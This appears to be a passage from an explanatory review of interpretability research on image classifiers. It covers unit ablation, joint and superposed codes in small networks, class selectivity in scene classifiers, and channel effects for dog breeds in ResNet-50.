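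The researchers then trained more networks with dropout, silencing one unit in a chosen layer on every pass. This reduced that layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold with almost no change in accuracy. Redundancy rose only in the first of the three layers, and only moderately. Ablating a unit in the altered layer lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks.

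Gutknecht and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the damage, and this bound rises with a unit's vulnerability. The actual damage can be greater because the weights in the later layers stay fixed.

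## Small networks whose joint codes can be read from the weights

The measures in the previous section describe what an observer could learn from a layer's activations, but not how the weights produce a joint code. The weights are easiest to follow in small networks with on-off inputs. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained such networks to evaluate logical formulas, then used the signs of the weights to identify which hidden units handle which part of a formula.

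### Two ANDs that share a unit

One example is a single unit that computes the AND of two inputs, ReLU(x_3 + x_6 − 1). If both inputs are on, the total is 2 − 1 = 1. If only one is on, the total is 0, and if neither is on, the ReLU changes −1 to 0. With a bias of 0 instead of −1, the same weights would give an OR.

A layer soon runs out of units if every AND needs its own. Alternatively, several units can compute each AND, and different ANDs can share units. Suppose *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are on-off inputs, units 1 and 2 serve "*a* and *b*", and units 2 and 3 serve "*c* and *d*":

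h_1 = ReLU(a + b − 1)

h_2 = ReLU(a + b + c + d − 1)

h_3 = ReLU(c + d − 1)

The output for each AND is the average of its two units.

| Inputs on | h_1 | h_2 | h_3 | Output for "*a* and *b*" | Output for "*c* and *d*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *a*, *b* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *a*, *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

When only *a* and *b* are on, the output for "*c* and *d*" should be 0, so the 0.5 in that row is interference from the shared unit. A threshold of 0.75 still gives the right answers when at most two inputs are on. With *a*, *b* and *c* on, the interference reaches 1, and the output for "*c* and *d*" wrongly exceeds the threshold.

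Longer codes reduce the interference. If each AND had four units and shared one of them, the same two cases would give 0.25 and 0.5, both safely below the threshold.

In the three-unit network, unit 1 is used for only one AND and could identify it alone. If a third AND, "*e* and *f*", uses units 1 and 3, every unit is used for two ANDs. When one AND is true and all other inputs are off, the active units are 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 1 and 3. Only the pair identifies the AND, so this is a conjunctive code. Three ANDs on three units take as many units as giving each AND its own, but four units have six possible pairs and five units have ten.

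### Sorting weights by sign

The signs of the weights are enough to recover the two ANDs in the original example.

| Unit | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | 0 | 0 | − |
| 2 | + | + | + | + | − |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | + | + | − |

The columns for *a* and *b* match, as do the columns for *c* and *d*, so each pair of inputs feeds the same set of units. Adler and colleagues call such a set a feature channel. In a trained network with 16 hidden units, they found overlapping channels, where a single unit could respond to inputs from several logical features. This is an example of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. They also sorted the hidden units by the sign of their weight to the output, which separates units that add evidence for the formula being true from those that add evidence against it.

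Most of the formulas were ORs of several ANDs, but Adler and colleagues also tested formulas with negated inputs, plain ORs, ANDs of ORs, and networks with several outputs. None of the tasks used real images, and the inputs to the "vision" task were one-dimensional patterns. In a similar toy setting, *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) reports that the connections in a "winning ticket", the smaller network worth keeping, are already close to the final codes before training.

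The number of codes that fit in a layer depends on how much they may overlap. If codes of four units cannot share any units, a layer of 16 units fits only four codes. If any two codes may share at most one unit, the layer fits 20, because 16 units form 120 pairs, each code contains six pairs, and no pair may occur in two codes. This maximum grows roughly with the square of the number of units.

Adler and Shavit proved a similar limit, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A network of width *m*, with fixed depth and precision, can compute at most about m²/log m ANDs if it must be able to compute any requested list of them. A layer that only has to store sparse features can hold exponentially many.

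With 20 codes, each unit is used in five ANDs. If one input from each of those five ANDs is on, the shared unit outputs 5 − 1 = 4. Averaging this over a four-unit code gives 1, so all five ANDs appear true at once although none is. Errors occur in groups because the ANDs share units.

Li, Jiang and colleagues calculated how such bursts affect the code size a network needs in *The Ball and the Box* (2026). They stored *m* on-off features in one vector, with *k* of them on at a time, and gave every pair of features an output unit for its AND. When *k* is very small compared with *m*, the vector needs about 16k log m dimensions to bring the expected number of wrong ANDs close to zero. Half as many are enough to make all the ANDs correct with near certainty, because rare bursts raise the average number of errors much more than the chance of having any. Both figures assume a threshold midway between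 the scores for one and two active inputs. Moving the threshold towards the score for two active inputs divides both figures by four, because far more ANDs are false than true.

### Computing every pair at once

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) investigated how few hidden units can compute many ANDs. The Universal-AND problem, which Hänni and colleagues posed in 2024, requires a hidden layer in which the AND of each pair of inputs can be recovered as a weighted sum of the units. Newgas's main network had 1,000 hidden ReLU units and 100 inputs, exactly three of them on at a time. The inputs form 4,950 pairs, so there were about five ANDs per hidden unit.

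Hänni and colleagues had proposed a design much like the example above. Each unit receives a small random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, and the output for a pair averages the units that receive both inputs. Training produced a different solution, in which every unit contributed to every AND. Each unit had a substantial weight on every input, close to one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

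For any pair of inputs, the hidden units fall into four groups. The table uses these typical weights and a bias of 0.05, and leaves out the effect of other inputs.

| Weights on the two inputs | Approximate number of units | Neither on | First on | Second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 560 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 190 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 190 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
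| −0.25 and −0.25 | 60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output layer adds the averages of the groups with matching weights, subtracts the averages of the two mixed groups, and multiplies the result by 4. This gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The mixed groups are active when one input is on without the other, so their activity is evidence against the AND.

The subtraction also removes most of the interference. If the second input is off, its weight makes no difference, so units with weights of 0.1 and 0.1 behave on average like units with weights of 0.1 and −0.25. The other two groups match in the same way. The groups' contributions therefore cancel on average, whatever other inputs are on. Some random error remains because each group has a limited number of units.

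With the typical weights and 1,000 units, the output should be about 1.05 when both inputs are on. When neither input is on, it should vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.12. With 100 units, that standard deviation would be about 0.37, and the outputs for many false pairs would exceed a threshold of 0.5. Newgas found the same kind of solution over a wide range of layer sizes, with more error in smaller layers.

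The training objective penalized many of these errors only lightly. When three inputs are on, 3 pairs have both inputs on, 291 have one on, and 4,656 have none on. Newgas weighted the loss to make these three groups contribute equally, so an error on one of the 4,656 pairs counted about 1/1,550 as much as the same error on a true AND. A task that required every answer to be right would need more units.

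Newgas estimates that the dense solution is more accurate than Hänni's sparse design when few inputs are on, but the estimate is based on how errors scale in large layers. Hänni's design connects each unit to a fraction log²m/√d of the inputs, for *m* inputs and *d* units. With 100 inputs and 1,000 units, each unit would connect to about 0.67 of the inputs (using natural logarithms), so the design would not be sparse at that size either.

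Sorting weights by sign would not reveal the ANDs in Newgas's network, because any two inputs have weights of the same sign in about 62% of the units and no pair stands out. The difference from Adler's networks probably comes from the task. A formula links particular inputs, whereas Universal-AND treats all pairs alike, so nothing in training favors giving one pair its own set of units.

Newgas also froze the first layer at random weights and trained only the output layer, which could still recover the ANDs in much the same way. Two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. Shi and colleagues describe a related proof that suitable random layers already make every pairwise AND readable. Being able to read an AND from a layer therefore doesn't show that training put it there or that later layers use it.

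The setup avoids several difficulties of a larger network. Every input has a single meaning and its own connection, and every AND has its own output, so the hidden layer does not have to decode a compressed input. The output layer has about ten million weights, so only the hidden units are scarce. The inputs are also sparse and nearly independent. When ten or more inputs were on at once, training began to favour poorer solutions, such as adding an AND's two inputs instead of computing the AND.

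### Moving a code to other units

An intervention can test whether a network's output depends on a code read from its weights. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, ran such a test on a network with 50 hidden ReLU units. Its task was to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, about two of which were nonzero at a time.

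Each input had large positive weights, about 0.34 on average, to five to seven units, and slightly negative weights to the others. Each unit served 10 to 12 inputs, so no single unit could identify an input. When the researchers placed the hidden activations from one input on the units belonging to another, the network's strongest output matched the second input for every pair with codes of equal length. The output therefore depends on which units are active together, not on their particular activation values.

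The loss depended on how much the codes overlapped, and hardly at all on exactly which units each code used. The researchers replaced the trained codes with artificial ones in which each input used five units and each unit served the same number of inputs. This raised the loss to 1.67 times that of the trained network. When they first rearranged the artificial codes to reduce overlap, the loss was only 1.12 times that of the trained network.

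The loss determined whether this network shared units. When the researchers trained it to minimise the average squared error, as is usual for such tasks, it computed half of the outputs well and ignored the rest. Shared codes appeared when they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more heavily than many small ones. Every other exponent they tried above 2 gave the same result. The experiment did not test cross-entropy, the loss that image classifiers usually minimise, which is based on the probability assigned to the correct class.

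An earlier version of the task appeared to produce sharing even with squared error, because the network did better than one that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the other 50. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to an unintended feature of the design, which mixed small amounts of the other inputs into each target. The advantage disappeared without the mixing, and a network trained with mixing lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it on clean targets. Good overall performance with few units is therefore weak evidence for a joint code unless someone also examines the weights or intervenes on the units.

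### Units that divide a class between them

Different hidden units can also handle different parts of a class. Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, studied this with 30 synthetic patterns grouped into two classes. Each pattern consisted of five active entries in a list of 500 numbers, to which the researchers added random noise. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden ReLU units on the class labels alone.

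The network learned to separate patterns that the labels did not distinguish. In the units that most influenced the output, training raised the totals for patterns that already produced high ones and lowered the totals for other patterns of the same class. Peiffer and colleagues call this "winner-take-most". Some units ended up separating two patterns of the same class more strongly than patterns from different classes. The random starting weights determined which patterns each unit came to favour.

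They identified three necessary conditions: several hidden units, a nonlinear activation function, and enough noise in the training data. Their ablations changed the training setup instead of disabling units in a finished network. They trained one network with a single hidden unit, one without ReLU, and one on less noisy data. In each case, the hidden units separated the two classes without specialising in patterns, and accuracy was only about 80%.

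The conditions fit the researchers' explanation of how specialisation develops. Once the network classifies most examples correctly, the noisiest ones dominate the loss and push some patterns in the wrong direction. An example that doesn't activate a ReLU unit doesn't affect that unit's incoming weights, so a pattern that rarely activates the unit weakens relative to one that often does. Other units must then classify the weakened patterns, which is impossible with only one hidden unit.

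The lower accuracy is weaker evidence that specialisation itself helps. Without ReLU, the network can compute only a weighted sum of its inputs, and a network with a single hidden unit is almost as limited. Training on less noisy data leaves the network less prepared for noisy inputs. Each change could reduce accuracy even if specialisation had no benefit.

This division of labour combines units with an OR, whereas a conjunctive code combines them with an AND. Suppose half the 1s in a test set have a base line and the other half have a short slanted stroke at the top. Unit *p* is on for a stem with a base, unit *q* is on for a stem with a slanted stroke, and the score for "1" is p + q − 0.5. With either unit ablated, the network misses half the 1s, and with both ablated, it misses them all. The pairwise excess is 100 − 50 − 50 = 0, compared with −100 for the loop and stem and +100 for perfect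 backups.

Two backup units also form an OR, but either one is enough for the same image, whereas here each image depends on only one unit. Ablation can reveal this division of labour. Ablating *p* affects different 1s from ablating *q*, while ablating the loop unit affects the same 9s as ablating the stem unit. Unit 20 in Meyes and colleagues' digit network may be part of such a division.

A trained classifier may contain both arrangements. Units *p* and *q* each compute an AND of two strokes, and the score for "1" combines them with an OR. This has the same form as the ORs of ANDs that Adler and colleagues used.

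### From on-off inputs to photographs

These small networks show that weighted sums and ReLUs are enough for joint codes, and that ordinary training can find them. Because their codes are known, the networks can also be used to test other methods. For example, one could run Hintze and Adami's greedy search on the 50-unit network and check whether it recovers the five to seven units that serve each input.

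Reading codes from weights is harder in a classifier trained on photographs because nobody has specified the features. The first layer receives pixels, and the sign of a weight on one pixel has no logical meaning by itself. Deeper layers receive the activations of other units, and an experimenter would first have to establish what those activations mean.

Signs may still matter in such networks. *The Sign Code* (2026) separates the activations of deep classifiers, not their weights, into signs and magnitudes. Flipping 20% of the signs at random reduced accuracy to chance, while replacing every magnitude reduced it much less. Part of this difference may arise because flipping the signs changes the activations more. Flipping 20% of them leaves an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original activations, where 1 means the same direction. Giving all the activations the same magnitude would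 leave a similarity of about 0.8 if they were normally distributed around zero.

Features in photographs also tend to occur together. Suppose inputs *a* and *c* in the three-unit example stood for fur and a snout, which appear together in most pictures of dogs. Unit 2 would then be active for most dogs, and the output for each AND would usually start from 0.5 instead of 0. This interference is rare when inputs are sparse and independent, but here it would be common, and we could not tell from the weights alone how often it occurs.

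## Removing units from scene classifiers, class by class

The features of a photograph classifier are hard to read from its weights, so researchers usually ablate its units and measure what the network gets worse at. Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that units that respond much more strongly to one class than to the others matter no more than other units to a network's overall performance, even though they are an obvious place to start.

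### Measuring class selectivity

To measure a unit's class selectivity, they averaged its activation over the test images of each class. If μ_max is the highest of these averages and μ_rest is the mean for all the other classes, then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A unit that averages 6 on bedrooms and 2 on other scenes has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. Selectivity is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

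In the loop-and-stem network, the loop unit is on for two digits and has a selectivity of 0.8, while the stem unit is on for four and has a selectivity of 0.5. Yet removing either makes the network miss every 9. A unit that was on for every digit except 9 would have a selectivity of only 0.06, even though it would identify a 9 by being off.

The index also depends on the number of classes. If a unit is equally active for *k* of *n* classes and off for the rest, its selectivity is (n − k)/(n + k − 2). With 365 classes, a unit shared by ten of them has a selectivity of 355/373, or 0.95. A value near 1 therefore doesn't mean the unit can identify a class on its own.

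Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's selectivity with the rise in test loss after its removal. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a network trained on MNIST digits and −0.428 in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. More selective units therefore tended to matter less in the CIFAR-10 network, though the negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units again did no more damage than removing others. In DeepMind's (2018) summary, "cat neurons" may be easier to interpret but aren't more important.

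The researchers also suggested that highly selective units might be harmful. Part of their evidence was that batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations and usually helps networks generalise, lowered selectivity. It also increased the information single units carried about the class. Both effects can occur together because a unit that carries a little information about many classes has low selectivity.

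### One bed detector among 365 scenes

Morcos and colleagues measured the average loss over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, looked at each class separately. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs in 365 scene categories. They removed single units by setting each unit's weights and bias to zero.

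One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

The test set has 200 images of each class, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. If the overall drop is 0.2 points, the class drops add up to 0.2 × 365 = 73 points, though because of rounding the sum could be anywhere from about 37 to 110. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of these points, but contribute only 38/365 = 0.10 points to the overall drop. If a network went from recognising every bedroom to recognising none, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 points.

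Removing a waterfall detector lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed, but removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

Picking the worst-affected class exaggerates a unit's importance, because some class will do badly by chance. Suppose removing a unit changed the result on 4% of images at random, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. With 200 images per class, the worst of the 365 classes would typically lose about 4 points. With 50 images per class and 1,000 classes, as in the ImageNet test set, the worst class would lose about 9. A drop of 15 or 23 points on Places is too large to explain this way, but a 10-point drop on ImageNet might not be.

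As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of units by rotating the layer's activations, setting one coordinate to zero and rotating back. The worst-affected class generally lost less accuracy than it did when they removed individual units. Chance would inflate the worst drop in both cases, so the difference suggests that individual units are specialised.

In the AlexNet trained on Places, removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage overall but more damage to the worst-affected class. Selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's average importance but a much better guide to its importance for that class, so the two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also used selectivity to predict which class would suffer most, and were right for 38% of units in networks they had not used to fit the predictor.

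The sum of the sizes of a unit's weights predicted both kinds of damage. This doesn't seem to hold for single connections. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ranked individual weights in image classifiers twice, once by size and once by the accuracy lost when they set each weight to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by about 25% at most, compared with 10% expected by chance.

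*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) finds the class-level results unconvincing because the typical drop was around 8% and the 50% drop was an extreme case. It suggests that removing all 37 airplane units from a ResNet would probably impair airplane detection only slightly. Small drops from removing single units can't establish whether this is right, because removing a group may do much more damage than removing any one of its members.

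### Why related classes fail together

The waterfall detector also mattered for recognizing fountains and hot springs. A unit in the AlexNet trained on ImageNet responded to signs on a white background, and removing it made the network worse at recognizing ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Photographs of these otherwise dissimilar objects often contain lettering on a pale surface.

Classes that share a part can lose accuracy together because the network uses the same unit as evidence for each. If a bed counts towards both "bedroom" and "youth hostel", as floppy ears did for the two hounds, removing the bed detector should make the network mistake bedrooms for living rooms or offices more often than for youth hostels. This remains a prediction, because Zhou and colleagues reported which classes lost accuracy but not which wrong labels the network gave.

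Youth hostels may have lost more accuracy than bedrooms did because they depended more on the bed detector, or because their margins were smaller to begin with.

### Removing five or ten units

Zhou and colleagues also removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places. For each class, they repeatedly removed the remaining unit whose loss lowered accuracy on that class most. Averaged over the classes, accuracy on the chosen class fell by about 28 percentage points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. The network's average accuracy was only about 50% before any removals, so removing ten units eliminated most of a typical class's accuracy.

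The experiment shows that a small set of units matters to each class, but not that the units form a conjunction. Suppose ten units each add 1 to the margin of every bedroom image, and the original margins are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Removing one unit makes the classifier misclassify 10% of the bedroom images, removing five makes it misclassify half, and removing all ten makes it misclassify all of them. Removing random other units in the layer has no effect. The ten units only add evidence, and the pairwise excess is zero.

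If recognizing any bedroom instead required all ten units, the classifier would miss every bedroom after the first removal, and the other nine removals would change nothing. Measured accuracy kept falling between the fifth and tenth removals, so a rule this strict can't describe a typical class. But different images of a class might still depend on different small conjunctions of units.

The comparison with random sets doesn't help distinguish these cases. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units. If ten of them matter to a class, a random set of five will contain 0.2 of those ten on average. So the comparison shows that few units are important, but not how they combine. It would be more useful to compare the joint drop with the sum of the drops from removing each unit alone.

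Zhou and colleagues don't say whether they used separate images to choose the units and to measure the damage. If they used the same images for both, chance would have made the drops somewhat too large.

### Keeping twenty units out of 512

Three of the same researchers helped run a stricter version of this experiment. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another convolutional network trained on Places. For each class, they ranked the units by how much damage removing each one did on training images, then removed groups of units and measured the effect on separate images.

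They scored the network on how well it told each class apart from all the others, giving the class and the rest equal weight. A network that called every image a ski resort would therefore score 50%. This avoids the problem with the digit network's 5s, where a bias towards one answer could look like better recognition.

| Units in the last convolutional layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
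|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important removed | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important removed | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important kept | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results were similar for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. So about 4% of the units in this layer are necessary for most of the network's ability to recognise a class, and they are nearly sufficient for it.

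The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. These features are a plausible real counterpart to the loop and the stem, since each appears in many other scenes but the combination is typical of a ski resort. The network still did better than chance with all four units removed, so recognizing at least some ski resorts can't require all four. It might still require both snow and mountains, because several units in the layer can detect the same thing. Removing units one at a time, in pairs, and all together for a given concept would help test this.

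The units must also be shared between classes. The top-20 lists for 365 classes have 7,300 places in total, but there are only 512 units, so each unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes on average. A unit equally active for 14 classes and inactive for the rest would have a selectivity of 0.93, so a highly selective unit can still be part of a distributed code. Bau and colleagues found that the units important to the most classes also matched recognisable concepts best.

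Because classes share units, removing the 20 ski-resort units must also have harmed other classes. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, or about 255 points summed over all the classes, and the ski-resort class can account for at most 100 of these.

Bau and colleagues also tried changing the images instead of disabling units. They altered a ski-resort photograph almost invisibly so that the network labelled it a bedroom. Detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while detectors for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 altered images, the units whose activity changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original and false classes. This is useful support for the ablation results because the activations came from actual inputs, although unusual ones.

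### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding selectivity to the training objective:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random starting points.

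In ResNet-18 networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Accuracy returned to about its original level when selectivity fell to 0.12, and fell further when selectivity dropped below 0.10. In ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity about 2.5-fold did not lower accuracy, and reducing it about 20-fold lowered accuracy by around 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and a strong setting reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to about 25%.

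A network could avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units into weighted mixtures of units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective mixture. Averaged over the layers, its selectivity fell as the penalty increased, so the selectivity hadn't just moved into mixtures. But in the last two convolutional layers it hardly changed. The networks may have kept strongly class-specific signals there while spreading them over several units, which would be a distributed code. These layers are also the closest to the ones that Zhou's and Bau's groups examined.

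*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that studying class selectivity in single neurons may be a distraction. This seems too strong for networks trained in the usual way, where a unit's selectivity helps predict which classes it matters for. The training experiments show that a different solution can work as well or better, but they don't show that the units in an ordinary network are unimportant.

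*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training images. A network could therefore benefit from selective units early on and still work without them later.

Leavitt and Morcos at Meta AI (2020) reported that less selective networks cope better with blur and noise but are easier to fool with deliberate changes to the pixels. The second result fits the earlier finding that digit classifiers were harder to fool when the digits shared fewer units.

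### Units that carry information but can be removed

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared ablation with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a class from a set of activations. They used four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101. For each class, they divided a layer's units into four equal bands by how much more active the units were for that class than for others. They then divided each band into four by overall activity, which gave 16 groups of equal size.

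For each group, the researchers trained a probe on its activations, then set all the group's units to zero in the original network. They measured the damage by how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of 1,000 classes. They tested 50 classes in AlexNet and eight in the other networks.

The probes worked well on units more active for the chosen class and on units more active for other classes, but removing the latter had no effect on recognition of the chosen class. Removing the group that was both most selective and most active impaired recognition the most in all four networks, although removing other groups also impaired it in ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2.

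The size of the effect and the layer where it was largest varied by class. In AlexNet, removing the most selective and active group from the third convolutional layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average. For "junco", a kind of bird, no group in any layer moved the class by more than 60 places, and the largest effect was in a layer near the output. A few images with very large drops can dominate an average change in rank, so these figures don't show how many bookcases or juncos the network misclassified.

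Part of the mismatch arises because the ablation sets units to zero. A ReLU unit that is off for a class already outputs zero, so this ablation can't change how the network handles that class, even though the network may need the unit to be off to recognise it. In the loop-and-stem network, which identifies an 8 by a loop without a stem, setting the stem unit to zero leaves every 8 correctly classified, but setting it to 1 turns every 8 into a 9. The groups that favoured other classes may include units like this, but testing that would require switching them on.

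Like the information measures, a probe can also pick up information that the network ignores, because it learns its own weights.

### Tests on newer architectures

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use components called attention heads to pass information between them. In these networks too, removing heads can change accuracy on individual classes without changing the average. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) describes the effect of removing several heads linked to gender bias in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points on doctors and fell by 5.4 on nurses, while average accuracy over 19 affected classes stayed the same. The heads had led the model to label female doctors as nurses and inflated its accuracy on nurses.

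Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, looked for sets of hidden units that jointly influence the model's output. For each image, they chose one unit per layer, adding at each step the unit that gave the set the highest estimated joint effect on the correct answer. To estimate this effect, they raised the chosen units' activations together from zero to their actual values and added up the model's sensitivity to them along the way.

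Setting the chosen units to zero lowered accuracy by 2.4% in ViT-B-16, a standard vision transformer, and by 26.5% in MAE-B-16, which has almost the same structure but different initial training. Removing the most active unit in each layer changed accuracy by less than 0.1% in ViT-B-16 and lowered it by 2.8% in MAE-B-16, so activity alone poorly predicted a unit's contribution. Similar classes tended to use similar units, as in the scene networks.

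Removing larger groups can have abrupt effects. *Head Pursuit* (2025) gives results for LLaVA-NeXT-13B, a model that answers questions about images. The table shows what share of its original accuracy the model keeps after removing selected attention heads, alongside the median for random heads in the same layers.

| Images | 8 selected heads | 16 selected heads | 16 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
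| MNIST digits | 0.97 | 0.26 | 1.01 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

On digits, the first eight heads seem almost irrelevant and the next eight seem crucial. The other heads may have compensated when the first eight were removed, or removing the first eight may have eliminated most of the margin without changing many answers. Or the important heads may all be in the second group. Removing only the second eight would distinguish the last explanation from the other two.

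Other methods build up groups from single removals. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) studied convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They linked two units in successive layers if zeroing the first reduced the second's activation enough and both responded strongly to many of the same images. They tested one source unit at a time because the number of combinations grows exponentially. The method can therefore find two units when a later unit depends on both, but it can miss them when either one is enough to activate the later unit.

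Selectivity was more useful for finding units that serve a broad category. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model in which units with similar preferences lie close together. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in its vision encoder impaired face recognition. Activating 15% of the face-selective units made the model report faces for nearly all images. The second test shows that activity in these units can make the model answer "face", but it doesn't show that this activity normally distinguishes one face from another.

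Any of these ablations might do damage because the network is sensitive to a disturbance at that point, regardless of what information the removed part carried. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tests this on whole blocks, which contain many units. It replaces each block's output with its average, then compares the resulting damage with the damage from a disturbance of the same size with its channels shuffled. In the smallest MambaVision model, the two reduced overall accuracy by almost the same amount. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the real ablation reduced it by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled disturbance did.

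Removing all the blocks of one type from a MambaVision model did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing each block alone. Shuffled disturbances to the same blocks did not reproduce most of this excess, so it depended on what the blocks computed. For adjacent pairs of blocks, disturbances that preserved the alignment between the two reproduced most of the excess. A large joint effect can therefore come from two disturbances pushing the network in the same direction, even if neither block compensates for the loss of the other.

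Kousar and Zia averaged their results over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A block could matter to a few classes without changing the average much, as the bed detector did. Applying their shuffled control to the scene networks, one class at a time, would show how much of the drop in accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels came from losing the information about beds.

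## Dog breeds and groups of channels in ResNet-50

Dog breeds look more alike than most of the scenes in the previous section do. A pug and a Chihuahua both have a dog's nose, fur and four legs, so a classifier has to separate them by features they don't share. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so a network trained on it is a good place to look for joint codes that distinguish similar classes.

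### Redrawing a dog after changing one unit

Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, studied the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. They combined the classifier with StyleGAN-XL, an image generator that can produce pictures of every ImageNet class. The generator makes each picture from a list of numbers called a latent code. They generated 5,000 correctly classified pictures for each of several classes, recorded the classifier's activations on them, and fitted a linear regression that predicts the latent code from the activations. This let them change one activation, calculate the corresponding latent code and generate a picture from it.

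They did this for every unit, varying its activation between the lowest and highest values they had observed. They ran the new pictures through the classifier and measured how much the probability of the original class changed. They tested five breeds, with 100 starting pictures of each.

A unit counted as relevant to a breed if it changed that breed's probability by more than 0.15 on average. Some units passed this threshold for only one breed, and a few for several. One unit strongly affected the probabilities of the Chihuahua, Weimaraner, pug and schnauzer. Unlike with the other breeds, changing single units hardly affected the Border collie's probability.

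The researchers also correlated the effects of all units between breeds. The correlations among the Chihuahua, Weimaraner and pug were high, which suggests that the classifier relies on similar units for all three. The schnauzer and Border collie had low correlations. A Weimaraner is many times the size of a Chihuahua, but the first three breeds usually have short, smooth coats and the other two don't, so coat type may explain the high correlations.

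Unlike in ablation, changing a unit in this procedure affects the classifier only through the new picture. Suppose five units respond to a long snout, and each adds 1 to the margin. Ablating one lowers the margin by 1. Redrawing the dog with a shorter snout can reduce the activation of all five and lower the margin by up to 5. A unit can therefore count as relevant even if removing it alone would have little effect on the classification. The advantage is that the classifier always receives a complete, fairly realistic picture, so its activations are less likely to form a combination that no image would produce.

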